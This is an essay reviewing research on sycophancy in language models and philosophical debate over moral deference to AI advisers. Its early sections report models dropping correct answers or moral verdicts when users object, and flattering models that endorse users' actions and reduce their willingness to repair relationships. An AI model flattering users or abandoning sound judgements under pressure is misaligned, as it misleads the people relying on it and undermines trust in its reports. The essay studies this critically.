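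Recent measurements suggest that preference training is only part of the cause of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved versions of small open models from successive stages of training. Putting a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a question shifted even base models towards B, and a professor's claim had more effect than that of a stranger who is usually wrong. When the user objected to a correct answer without giving a reason, the base models largely kept it, while every later version gave it up more often. The increase began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, and in one model family preference training then reduced it.

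Those were multiple-choice questions with right answers. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested moral judgements in 741 saved versions of 30 models. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict for it, then had a user disagree and asked the model for its verdict again.

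Most models already gave way to user disagreement before fine-tuning. In OLMo-3 7B, disagreement at first raised the chance of a reversal by 24 percentage points more than a neutral remark did, and by 59 points more soon after instructions entered the training data. Fine-tuning and preference training typically changed how often a model gave way on average by about 11 points, up or down, but had much more effect on which questions it gave way on. On the peanut story, the chance that Hermes-3 would change its verdict rose from 12% to 94% when the user disagreed. Models that give way equally often on average can therefore fail on quite different questions, and users can't tell which ones.

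Both studies covered open models that answered without reasoning first, so the leading commercial models may behave differently.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, a flattering model made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also rated the flattering responses as better and trusted that model more. People misled by flattery are therefore likely to rate it highly, and training models on those ratings will make them more flattering.

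### Believing a moral claim on someone's word

Most people readily believe a physicist who tells them that matter has more than four phases. It seems odder to believe that eating meat is wrong just because a friend or a priest said so. The philosopher Sarah McGrath (2009) calls this *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference*. Deference is pure when you already have the relevant facts and take only the moral verdict from someone else. If you believe a vet who says that an operation would give your dog months of pain, you are deferring about a fact, even if that fact settles what you ought to do.

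Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), thinks the problem with moral deference is that you can learn from a trustworthy friend that something is wrong without understanding why. You then can't justify yourself to others or work out what to do when the case changes, and even when you do the right thing, you don't do it for the reasons that make it right. Someone who sells the laptop to their uncle only because a chatbot said so won't know what to do if the uncle then asks to pay in six months.

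Robert Howell (2014) imagines Google Morals, a service that answers every moral question correctly, and argues that relying on it could still show a lack of virtue or make virtue harder to develop.

Defenders of deference reply that it is common and often admirable. Paulina Sliwa, in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012), points out that people regularly ask friends for moral advice, sometimes because they know they are too involved to judge fairly. David Enoch, in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), argues that if someone else is more likely than you to know whether an action would wrong a third person, relying on your own judgement puts the third person at greater risk of being wronged. This argument is strong when the other person really is more reliable, but you have to know that they are, and McGrath has argued that moral expertise is hard to identify because there is no independent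 check on it.

Users could avoid much of this problem by treating a chatbot as a source of arguments, since, as Landes and colleagues note, a good reason is still good when it comes from an untrustworthy source. Their third study, with 663 people, suggests that users don't treat chatbots this way. AdviceAI recommended the selfish option, either with reasons or with only a restatement of the dilemma. Both versions were about equally persuasive and moved answers by 8 points on average. When the reasons were ridiculous, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated, people moved about 7 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and then defer.

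That may be a little harsh on the participants, because one of the reasons presented as good for breaking the promise was that the uncle would probably see it as a smart financial move. Better arguments might have persuaded more people than the bare recommendation did.

### Mathematics as evidence of moral judgement

The best argument for counting a model's mathematical record in favor of its moral advice is that moral reasoning contains inferences, and a model that proves theorems should be good at noticing when a conclusion doesn't follow. One moral argument has three premises: causing serious suffering for a trivial benefit is wrong, factory farming causes serious suffering, and its benefit is trivial. Together they imply that factory farming is wrong. But there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to accept or reject these four claims, and logic rules out only accepting all three premises and rejecting the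 conclusion. Someone who thinks cheap meat is a serious benefit can reject the third premise without making a logical mistake.

Consistency is another point in favour of AI moral advisers. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposed an AI that would judge consistently and without self-interest while taking the user's own principles into account. The ChatGPT of 2022 was very inconsistent, but *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) put each dilemma to later models 1,000 times. GPT-4o was still divided on the trolley problem, while o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering, said yes 99.2% of the time. An adviser that contradicts itself must be wrong at least some of the time, so this is progress, but a consistent adviser can still be wrong every time. A model that answers consistently when first asked may also change its answer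 when the user objects.

Models can also supply many facts that bear on moral questions, such as how often people recover from a stroke or what care homes cost. This is an advantage, but the evidence for it comes from tests of medical and financial knowledge, and a model's success at mathematical proofs adds very little to that evidence.

The main objection is that nobody can count a moral adviser's successes. Goldman's novice can check a prediction by waiting for the eclipse, but no event will show everyone whether euthanasia is wrong. Cases on which almost everyone agrees, like the peanut cookies, can discredit a model that gets them wrong, but they hardly distinguish a good adviser, because almost any adviser would get them right. On harder cases, the experts themselves disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) discusses MedEthEx, an early program that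 learned medical ethics from a professional ethicist's verdicts. The program needed one definite answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and at best it could predict what its own trainer would say.

The training signals also differ, since a proof checker rewards correct answers and a reward model rewards pleasing ones. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, mathematics training did little to improve the open-ended answers of a model that already followed instructions.

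Even so, people seem to infer good character from intelligence. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett) reports nine studies with 3,895 people. In one, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, whose intelligence then rose dramatically after a scientific breakthrough. The researchers defined intelligence narrowly, as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. Participants still thought, reasonably, that both would become better at understanding moral rules, but they also thought that both would care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. Ratings of how much they would care rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI on a seven-point scale.

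Myers and Everett consider this a risky inference, because an AI can become better at pursuing its goals without acquiring better goals. They acknowledge that more capable models currently tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, but attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. Someone who trusts a smarter model's values may therefore be roughly right today, but would be wrong about an equally smart model without that training.

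The study may overstate how much real news about AI would affect people. Its agents began with very low intelligence and became superhuman, and participants may have doubted that the agents could care about fairness at all when their intelligence was so low. Participants also knew almost nothing else about OmegaAI, whereas many people already have opinions about ChatGPT or Claude. In a similar study, the rise in intelligence made OmegaAI seem more trustworthy but no less dangerous.
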